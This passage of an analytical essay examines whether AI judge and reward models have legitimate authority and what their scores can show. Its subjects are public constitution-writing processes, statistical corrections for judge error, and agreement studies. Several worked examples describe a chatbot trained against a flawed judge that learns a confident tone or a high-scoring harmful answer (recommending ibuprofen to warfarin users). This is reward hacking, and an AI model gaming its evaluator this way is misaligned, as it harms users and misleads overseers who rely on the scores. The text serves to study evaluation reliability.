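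*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inclusion from participation: the people whose text goes into a language model have no meaningful say in what it becomes. This counts against the argument that a model represents people because it learned from the writing of millions of them. Even if a judge could perfectly predict how a representative panel would vote, its verdicts would be excellent evidence of the panel's views but, like an opinion poll, could not replace the vote itself. The public might have good reason to insist on the actual vote, for instance because people may change their minds once they know that the result will bind them.

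A judge model could still have borrowed authority. If a representative body chose the principles, a judge that applied them faithfully would be in the same position as the tax clerk. Coyne suggests something similar about constitutions written by the public, saying that the model extends the representative body's judgments rather than the designers'.

### How responsibility shifts

Coyne describes three ways a developer can confuse the roles, including self-defeat and fragmentation. In self-defeat, parts of the procedure work against each other, for instance when a developer wants community standards but dismisses annotators who disagree with its staff. Fragmentation comes from vague instructions. For example, OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether they should follow company policy, common opinion or their own views.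 Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

Fragmentation would be harder to notice with a single judge model. If ten people interpret a vague instruction differently, their rankings conflict and the developer sees low agreement. A single model might follow company policy on one question and common opinion on the next, but the developer would have no other rankings to compare with the model's.

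Coyne worries most about misattribution, a failure that occurs when the public description of a procedure doesn't match how it works. A developer that relies on independent experts or representatives can say it had good reason not to interfere, so some responsibility for the results seems to pass to them. But if the developer selected annotators for agreement and overruled the rest, it has kept most of the responsibility while appearing to give it away. Coyne compares this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering".

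A judge model makes it easier for a developer to claim independent review, because the model can't object to how the developer describes its role. Suppose a chatbot tells someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen, and the company explains that an independent safety judge passed the answer. If the company chose the judge, wrote its instructions and set the passing score at 1.5, "independent" means little more than that a different program ran the check. Good evidence that the judge was reliable would count in the company's favour but wouldn't make the judge independent.

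For this reason, Coyne sees an advantage in plain extension. It may be elitist, since a few designers decide for everyone, but at least somebody is clearly responsible when an output does harm.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The best-documented attempt to give a judge model a public mandate is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Huang and colleagues, the 1,002 US adults who took part were representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

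Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants who voted alike into two opinion groups, and multiplied together the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

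score(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B).

The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail. The formula gives the smaller group a good deal of protection, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. The groups had 708 and 386 members (slightly more in total than the reported number of participants). If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one supported a statement, it would have the support of about 82% of participants but would score only 0.5 and fail. The formula does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

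The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, so they took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public to make the two documents comparable. This cut-off had no democratic rationale. They then reworded the statements as instructions to a judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well in general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters compared the models and found no clear difference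 in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The researchers call this difference only just statistically significant.

The models also differed in when they refused to answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the standard model declined. But on political opinion questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals. A representative sample had asked for an impartial chatbot, whose answers would differ from the sample's own opinions. This supports Coyne's distinction between reporting what people think and carrying out what they decide.

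Because only the constitution differed, the experiment is good evidence that public principles can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model obeyed them, because Huang and colleagues did not measure adherence directly. *C3AI* (2025) observed that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow a given principle.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge examples rather than asking them for rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values conflict. They did not read the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had a judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement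 was most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the judge. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation and that the judge had been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. A model that applied the text strictly might have agreed with the public at a different rate.

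OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed amendments. In the first, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that made the judge agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. An internal review then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, and it concedes that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

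In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used the public as evidence. The participants' rankings informed the company, but it was free to reject what they implied. OpenAI is fairly open about this in the post, so it doesn't misattribute the decision to the public. It would if it later cited the exercise to claim that the public had chosen its model's rules.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, brought the public closer to the judge's actual instructions by using criteria that participants in the same study had rated from −10 to 10 or written themselves. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. To score a response on the full set, *CoVal* multiplies the average rating of each criterion the response meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, then adds the results. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as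 one with the same average that only its author rated.

A shorter version keeps about four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The short version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

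Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and both versions matched the crowd's average ordering on about three-quarters of pairs. Rubrics like these can thus predict an average ranking much better than one person's. They present the rubrics as a tool for diagnosis and debate, and warn that a higher score isn't always better.

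Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* dealt with broader questions, bringing together 503 people from India and the United States to discuss how to use agents and where they are useful. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, names Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. Such a forum can guide what companies build, but a judge model would need much more specific instructions.

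The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 had more than a dozen external reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of the reviewers, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic openly accepts that the constitution does not flow from the governed. Expert review may well have improved the text, but it doesn't make the reviewers representatives of Claude's users.

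### What reaches the judge

A public principle loses most of the information about the people behind it before it reaches a judge model. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement that nearly everyone supported and one that barely passed became instructions of the same form, and the judge received no vote counts. Huang and colleagues also left the trade-offs between principles to the model, so it had no guidance when principles conflicted. For example, nobody had voted on whether to prioritize respect or clarity if the most respectful answer to the warfarin question was not the clearest one.

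The public's principles also governed only part of the training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, which the new constitution did not affect, and the researchers used the same harmful prompts for both. Recruitment affects the outcome before training begins. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that most teams struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology.

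Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the usual formats for recording people's values lose important information. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity. Without those reasons, nobody can tell how either group would want a new case decided. Written principles can include reasons, but they think plain text has too little structure to be applied reliably. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They propose more structured representations of values, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

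*Alignment as Jurisprudence* favours constitutional training over the opaque choices of crowdworkers because people can at least read written principles and object to them. This is a real advantage, but people can read only the principles, while the chatbot learns from the judge model's verdicts. Taxpayers can appeal when a clerk misreads the law, but a judge model that misapplies "respectful" in training may do so thousands of times before anyone outside the company notices a change in the chatbot.

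### Authority through coordination

In 2012, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast proposed an account of social order in which a classification can have authority without a vote. In their account, a group needs some source, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, that publicly sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable. The source has authority if members of the group base their own penalties on what it announces. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, applies this account to AI agents.

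In a simple example, ten agents share an orchard. An agent that picks too much fruit gains 3 points and loses 1 for each agent that penalises it. It still comes out 1 point ahead if two others penalise it, but loses 6 points overall if all nine do. The penaliser also loses a little, so nobody wants to act alone. An announcement that everyone hears solves this problem because each agent then knows what the others will punish. The arrangement is stable when no agent can do better by following its own classification of what to punish while everyone else follows the announcement. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

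Sarkar and colleagues tested language-model agents in a fruit-harvesting game. Agents with an added component for learning norms were quicker than agents without it to identify which of several institutions the group obeyed, and better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. The researchers had programmed the rest of the group in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a population of agents would settle on an institution on its own.

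A judge model could acquire this kind of authority without an election. Suppose many companies run shopping agents, and all of them refuse to trade with any agent that fails a certain judge's evaluation. Each company then has a reason to act on that judge's verdicts, and would have much less reason to act on those of a more accurate judge that nobody followed.

The account doesn't fit training nearly as well. A developer who uses a reward model needs no one else's cooperation to change the chatbot's parameters, so no group's coordination could give the scores authority. Even among the shopping agents, coordination explains why companies follow the judge, but it doesn't show that they chose a good one. If every medical chatbot company relied on a judge that preferred answer B, it could be expensive for any one of them to leave the arrangement, but the answer would still cause bleeding in people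 on warfarin.

Some standards need no justification beyond agreement, such as which side of the road people drive on. A defender of judge models could reasonably make this argument about conventions like the format in which agents identify themselves. The argument doesn't extend to drug interactions, which are matters of fact, or to contested values, where people care what the rule is as well as whether there is one.

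### Whether accuracy is enough

Coyne cites three works for the claim that a system's outputs must be legitimate as well as correct: Purves and Davis's 2022 article on public trust and the use of algorithms in criminal justice, Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), and Schuster and Kilov's 2025 article on moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment. His own example is a chatbot asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. An accurate judge could recognise the correct answer, but whether the chatbot should give it or decline to discuss elections is a separate question. Coyne thinks the public should have a say in that decision because it affects how citizens discuss their own democracy.

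Someone who trusts accurate judges can reply that this objection hardly matters for most verdicts. A person on warfarin needs correct advice, and a representative panel that outvoted the pharmacists would make the advice worse. Coyne's view supports the reply, since he leaves decisions about medical doses to people with knowledge. The objection therefore applies mainly to questions that accuracy can't settle, but a general-purpose judge's scores don't show which questions those are.

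### Whether democracy is the right demand

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the demand itself in his 2023 article *Against "Democratizing AI"*. Coyne cites the article when he says that his own advice applies only if calls for democracy are well-founded. He also gives reasons to doubt those calls, noting that companies have property rights in their products and perhaps an interest in free expression through them, and that dispersing decisions among the public can leave nobody responsible for the results.

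A different worry is that companies are the wrong place to make democratic decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic's constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that a thorough document can make open political questions look settled. On this view, legislatures and treaties should determine whether AI may select bombing targets. Better surveys by a company wouldn't help, and might do harm by making its private rules look more democratic than they are.

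Supporters of public input can answer with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument, which Huang and colleagues adopt, that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair procedure. Legislatures are also too slow and too remote to write instructions for every comparison a judge model makes, so somebody else has to fill in the detail, and a representative panel may have a better claim to do it than the company's staff. These arguments don't fully answer the objection, because the company can stop consulting the panel whenever it likes.

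Some recent proposals would take that choice away from the company. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, favours a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, though her subject is the speed of development. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company could ignore all three, but it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of them.

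Frazier's council would come much closer than a survey to meeting Coyne's conditions for authority, because its members would be representative and a company that overruled them would lose the contracts. But the council would choose only the text of the constitution. Companies would own the models that apply that text in training, so Frazier would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, test how models trained under each constitution behave.

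## Formal results: what a judge's score can establish

A judge model will sometimes misapply its standard, whoever set it. Statisticians have long dealt with imperfect tests, especially in medicine, where a screening test misses some people who have a disease and wrongly flags some who don't. Their methods show what a developer can infer from an imperfect judge's verdicts and what requires other evidence.

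### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge model marks a chatbot's answers about medication "pass" or "fail". Pharmacists label a sample of those answers good or bad, and the developer finds that the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The developer then runs the judge on thousands of new answers, and 62% pass. The developer wants to know what share of all the new answers is good.

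If the share of good answers is θ, the pass rate is 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ), or 0.2 + 0.7θ. Setting this equal to 0.62 gives θ = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. In 1,000 answers, the 600 good ones produce 540 passes and the 400 bad ones produce 80, for a total of 620.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. In general form,

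θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1),

where p is the observed pass rate, q1 is the share of good answers the judge passes (its sensitivity), and q0 is the share of bad answers it fails (its specificity). Here q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.8. The correction assumes that every answer is either good or bad, that the human labels are true, and that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. The error rates must also be the same for the labelled answers and the new ones.

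The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, and 0.7 in this example. Because J is below 1, raw pass rates understate differences in quality. If two chatbots' shares of good answers differ by 10 points, their pass rates differ by only 7. This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than two-thirds of a chatbot's answers are good, and too low when more than two-thirds are. If 90% were good, for example, 83% would pass.

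The corrected figure is also only an estimate. With 1,000 new answers, and labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%. Judging a million answers instead would narrow it only to about 53% to 67%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

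If J is zero, the formula divides by zero. A judge that never recognises a certain kind of fault will report none, however common the fault is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge used on transaction agents, therefore argues that a reported fault rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

Even a good correction applies only to the total. Of the 620 answers that pass, 540 are good, so a passed answer has an 87% chance of being good, but the correction can't show which 80 are bad. A gate needs to be right about individual answers, so an accurate overall rate is a weaker reason to use a judge as a gate than to use it for progress reports.

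### When training changes the answers

Suppose the developer now trains the chatbot on the judge's verdicts, and the chatbot learns a confident tone that the judge tends to mistake for quality. The share of good answers stays at 60%, but the judge now passes 50% of the bad ones. The observed pass rate rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 74%. Using the old error rates, the developer calculates (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.7 and reports that about 77% of answers are good.

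The report shows a gain of 17 points although nothing has improved. The correction has made the estimate less accurate, since the raw rate of 74% is closer to the truth. Dividing by J, which is 0.7 here, enlarges any error that enters the formula, and a smaller J would enlarge it more.

Some changes in the answers would have been harmless. If training had really raised the share of good answers to 80% without changing the judge's error rates, 76% would have passed and the formula would have returned exactly 80%. The method still works when the proportions of good and bad answers change, provided the judge's error rates on each kind stay the same, and Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over its rivals. But pass rates of 74% and 76% are almost the same, so the developer can't tell from them whether the answers have improved or the judge is passing a larger share of the bad ones.

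The same problem arises when a developer measures a judge's errors on one model and applies the figures to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. The judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen 2.5 (J = 0.38).

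Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing a correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the measured difference in J was compatible with zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

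Researchers who apply the correction don't always have the labels to test this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviews and assumed they also held for comparisons between human reviews, which it calls "plausible but untested". *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs, which can help if the developer has labels for every group. It wouldn't help with the confident tone in the example, because the labelled sample dates from before the chatbot learned that tone.

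### How many labels a judge can save

A developer could avoid the problem by asking the pharmacists to label fresh answers after every round of training. The judge might still help by reducing the number of labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this reduction.

They assume that both the true scores and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail, and that people label a random sample of the outputs. The developer wants an estimate with no systematic error, and doesn't try to model which questions the judge gets wrong. Their main theorem also assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right. This last condition holds when a new model is better than any judge available to assess it.

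Under these assumptions, even unlimited verdicts from the judge can at most halve the number of labels the developer needs for a given precision, for example from 1,000 to 500.

The proof uses prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of answers, and the developer calculates the judge's pass rate on that sample minus the true share of good answers in it. The developer then subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on all the other answers. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, and Dorner and colleagues show that no other method is more precise under their assumptions. The refined version can save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, so the rest of the proof shows that ρ² can't exceed one half.

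Suppose the chatbot has improved until 95% of its answers are good, while the judge still passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Of 1,000 answers, 950 are good, and the judge fails 95 of them. It also fails 40 of the 50 bad ones, so 95 of its 135 "fail" verdicts are wrong. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it judges, at least half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong.

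The squared correlation, ρ², equals J multiplied by the difference between the share of bad answers among the fails and their share among the passes. The first share can't exceed one half and J can't exceed 1, so ρ² can't exceed one half. In this example, ρ² is 0.7 × (0.296 − 0.012), or about 0.2, so using the judge saves about one label in five.

The theorem does not cover the original chatbot, because 60% of its answers are good and the judge agrees with the pharmacists 86% of the time. A larger saving is possible in such cases, but for this judge ρ² is still only about 0.5. Without the judge, the pharmacists' labels on 200 random answers would give an interval of about 53% to 67%. Combining those labels optimally with unlimited verdicts from the judge would narrow it to about 55% to 65%, the same as 400 labels alone would give. As the chatbot improves, the same judge becomes less useful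 for measuring it.

Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the possible saving stayed below half except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of a pass or fail helped a little, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for this case when the developer uses prediction-powered inference.

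Judges can still be useful under this result. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A weak model can also judge a strong one accurately when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge only has to confirm that the answer mentions bleeding. The limit applies to human judges too, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the chatbot save no more expert labels than a model with the same error rates.

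High agreement alone doesn't establish how useful a judge is. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes nine in ten at random, without reading them, agrees with the pharmacists 82% of the time. Its overall pass rate is also right. But its verdicts give no information about which answers are good, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Ranking chatbots without labels

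Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several chatbots is best. This requires less of a judge than measuring how good each one is, and under some conditions it can be done without reference labels. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) work out when the true ranking can be recovered from a judge's scores alone, assuming an unlimited number of scores.

Their positive result concerns scoring with two levels, such as pass and fail. If the judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot, and it passes good answers more often than bad ones, even a weak judge's scores are enough to recover the ranking. With the judge from the example, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.7θ. A developer who didn't know the 0.2 or the 0.7 couldn't calculate θ, but would know that the pass rate rises with θ, so the chatbot with the highest pass rate is the best. If a judge's error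 rates may be different for its own answers, the ranking can still be recovered with two judges and at least four chatbots.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of equal error rates. After the training described earlier, the chatbot's pass rate is 0.5 + 0.4θ. Its quality could fall from 60% to just above 30% and its pass rate would still exceed the original 62%, so the judge could rank a much worse chatbot above the original.

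Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which a judge ranks models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Two models get the same 80 right. One also gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, and the other gets 15. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and is marked wrong, so the model with 95 correct answers scores only 85, while the one with 85 correct answers scores 95.

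Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more levels, some rankings can't be recovered even if the judge treats every chatbot alike and gives the lowest mark less often as true quality rises. For example, a judge might mark answers 1 for bad, 2 for fair and 3 for good. One developer believes all its marks are right. Another believes it gives a 1 to one in five fair answers and marks all other answers correctly.

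| | Marks of 1, 2 and 3 for 100 answers | Average quality if every mark is right | Average quality if one fair answer in five gets a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 38, 20, 42 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| Chatbot Y | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

On the second developer's view, chatbot Y gave 75 fair answers, of which 60 were marked 2 and 15 were marked 1. Only 5 of its answers were actually bad. Chatbot X had fewer fair answers, so it gains less from the same adjustment and falls behind. Both developers can explain every mark, and a million more marks in the same proportions wouldn't show which of them is right. A pharmacist could quickly find out by looking at some of the answers marked 1.

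Vossler and colleagues accept that such scales can still be useful, since every plausible assumption about the judge's errors may give the same ranking when two chatbots receive very different marks. They recommend stating beliefs about those errors as probabilities and checking how much the ranking depends on them. Their result gives developers some reason to prefer yes-or-no verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5. But yes-or-no verdicts also lose their guarantee if the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. That will happen if "bad" covers both a missing detail and dangerous advice, the judge catches one more often than the other, and the chatbots have different faults.

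### Why a small average error is not enough

Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores may not produce a good chatbot, even if those scores were nearly always right in testing. Reward models are usually tested on answers like those they learned from, but training the chatbot changes how often different answers appear. It makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that score highly by mistake.

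Suppose that before training, the chatbot answers the warfarin question well 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives answer C, a polished recommendation of ibuprofen. The reward model correctly scores the good answers 2, but it gives answer C a 3 when it deserves 0. Its average error is only 0.003 points, and a test on 300 random answers would miss answer C about three times in four.

With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of C by e^((3−2)/0.1), or about 22,000. The odds go from 999 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favour, so the trained chatbot recommends ibuprofen about 96% of the time. With β at 1, the factor would be only 2.7 and C would remain rare. The penalty can therefore prevent the disaster, but it also limits any improvement the reward model has correctly identified.

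An even smaller average error wouldn't necessarily help. If C appeared once in 100,000 answers and scored 3.5, the average error would be 0.000035, but with β at 0.1 the trained chatbot would still give C about 97% of the time. A case like this exists for any β and any average error above zero, because the bad answer can be made rarer and its score somewhat higher.

A limit on the largest error would guarantee a limit on how much worse the highest-scoring answer could be than the best one. If every score were within 0.1 points of the truth, the gap could be at most 0.2 points. But nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give. The calculation showing that training can fail assumes that training reaches the exact solution, whereas real training learns from answers the chatbot happens to produce and might never come across one that appears once in 100,000. The argument therefore shows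 that a low error on the original answers can't rule out failure, not that training will fail.

### Rare errors with enormous scores

Developers rely on the penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, where the reward model's errors should be small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine this approach in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and find that whether staying close is enough depends on how quickly very large errors become rare.

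A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than any exponential decline would allow. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while human height is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, that model's answers can be no better on average than the original's.

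Suppose the chance of an answer scoring above x is 1/x². Then one answer in a million scores above 1,000, and those answers score 2,000 on average. A model that gave them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would gain about 20 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.08. If it used answers scoring above 100,000 instead, it would need them only once in 10,000 answers for the same gain, and the divergence would fall to about 0.001. The developer would see a large rise in reward, although users would hardly notice a difference.

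This trick stops working when the tails are light. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x), either version would have a divergence of about 10, because the extreme answers would be so improbable to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty makes the best model's true quality rise without limit.

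A similar contrast appears when a developer keeps only answers that score above a high threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality and are independent of it, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers approaches that of unselected ones.

The practical danger depends on how real reward models' scores are distributed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The theorem shows only that a bad model with a high reward exists, and training may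 well produce a different one.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed problem but doesn't remove answer C, whose score of 3 would fit under any sensible cap. The favorable result for light tails also requires error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't in real training. For example, a reward model that overrates confidence may make its largest errors on the answers that are most confidently wrong.

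### What fresh labels can and cannot supply

In the running example, new labels correct the estimate. The pharmacists mark answers from the trained chatbot, and the developer finds that the judge now passes half of the bad ones. The corrected figure becomes (0.74 − 0.5) / 0.4, which is 60% again. But J has fallen to 0.4, so with 1,000 new answers and another 200 labels, the interval runs from about 45% to 75%, nearly twice as wide as before. The developer therefore needs more labels to get the same precision when the judge becomes less reliable.

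A judge model can therefore have some epistemic authority under these results, but only over the kinds of output on which someone has recently checked it. Raz's argument for deferring to an accurate judge depends on the same condition.

The mathematics doesn't involve practical authority. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on which answers are good, or have a rule for resolving their disagreements, and treat the result as the truth. If the company replaced the pharmacists with its marketing department, the formulas would work equally well, and the corrected 60% would be a sound estimate of the share of answers the marketing department likes.

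## Agreement studies: whether judge models measure what they claim to

The formulas for correcting a judge's errors work with whatever labels a developer supplies. Developers usually get these labels from people and defend a judge model by citing how often its verdicts match the people's. This agreement rate is easy to calculate, but it can make a judge look much better than it is.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

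The best-known early test is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted to know which chatbots people preferred, something the multiple-choice tests of the time couldn't show. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and mathematics, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better answer. As judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

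This let developers argue that if a judge agrees with people as well as they agree among themselves, hiring more people adds little but cost. But when the researchers in the same paper showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. The test was hard, since people might not have been able to tell some of these answers apart either. Three worked examples in the instructions raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues left them out of their main tests, partly because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Later studies have confirmed that text unrelated to quality can sway judge models.

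### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a pharmacist and a judge model each pass 900 of 1,000 answers about medication, and give the same verdict on 850 of them.

| | Pharmacist passes | Pharmacist fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 825 | 75 |
| Judge fails | 75 | 25 |

The judge and the pharmacist agree on 85% of the answers, but the judge caught only 25 of the 100 that the pharmacist failed. They agree mostly because both pass most answers. A judge that passed nine in ten answers at random would agree with the pharmacist on 82% of them, with both passing 81% and both failing 1%.

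Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the pharmacist 90% of the time, compared with 85% for this judge, but its kappa would be 0.

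If the pharmacist and the judge had each passed half of the answers, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. An agreement rate therefore means little without the share of answers that each side passes. Even kappa doesn't distinguish a judge that passes dangerous advice from one that blocks good advice, and it doesn't measure whether the pharmacist was right.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested judge models on 534 items from eight tasks, such as recognising harmful advice or checking an answer against a reference. The items included similar numbers of good and bad outputs. The study began with 37 models and five styles of instruction. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. The paper concludes that judge models are a viable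 alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

This is one of the more favourable recent results, but one person labelled all 534 items. The study can therefore show that the models agree with that person, but not whether a second person would have agreed with the first more or less than the models did.

### When a model may replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether a judge model can replace a human rater. The test compares how well the judge agrees with a group of human raters to how well a member of that group agrees with the others. It needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

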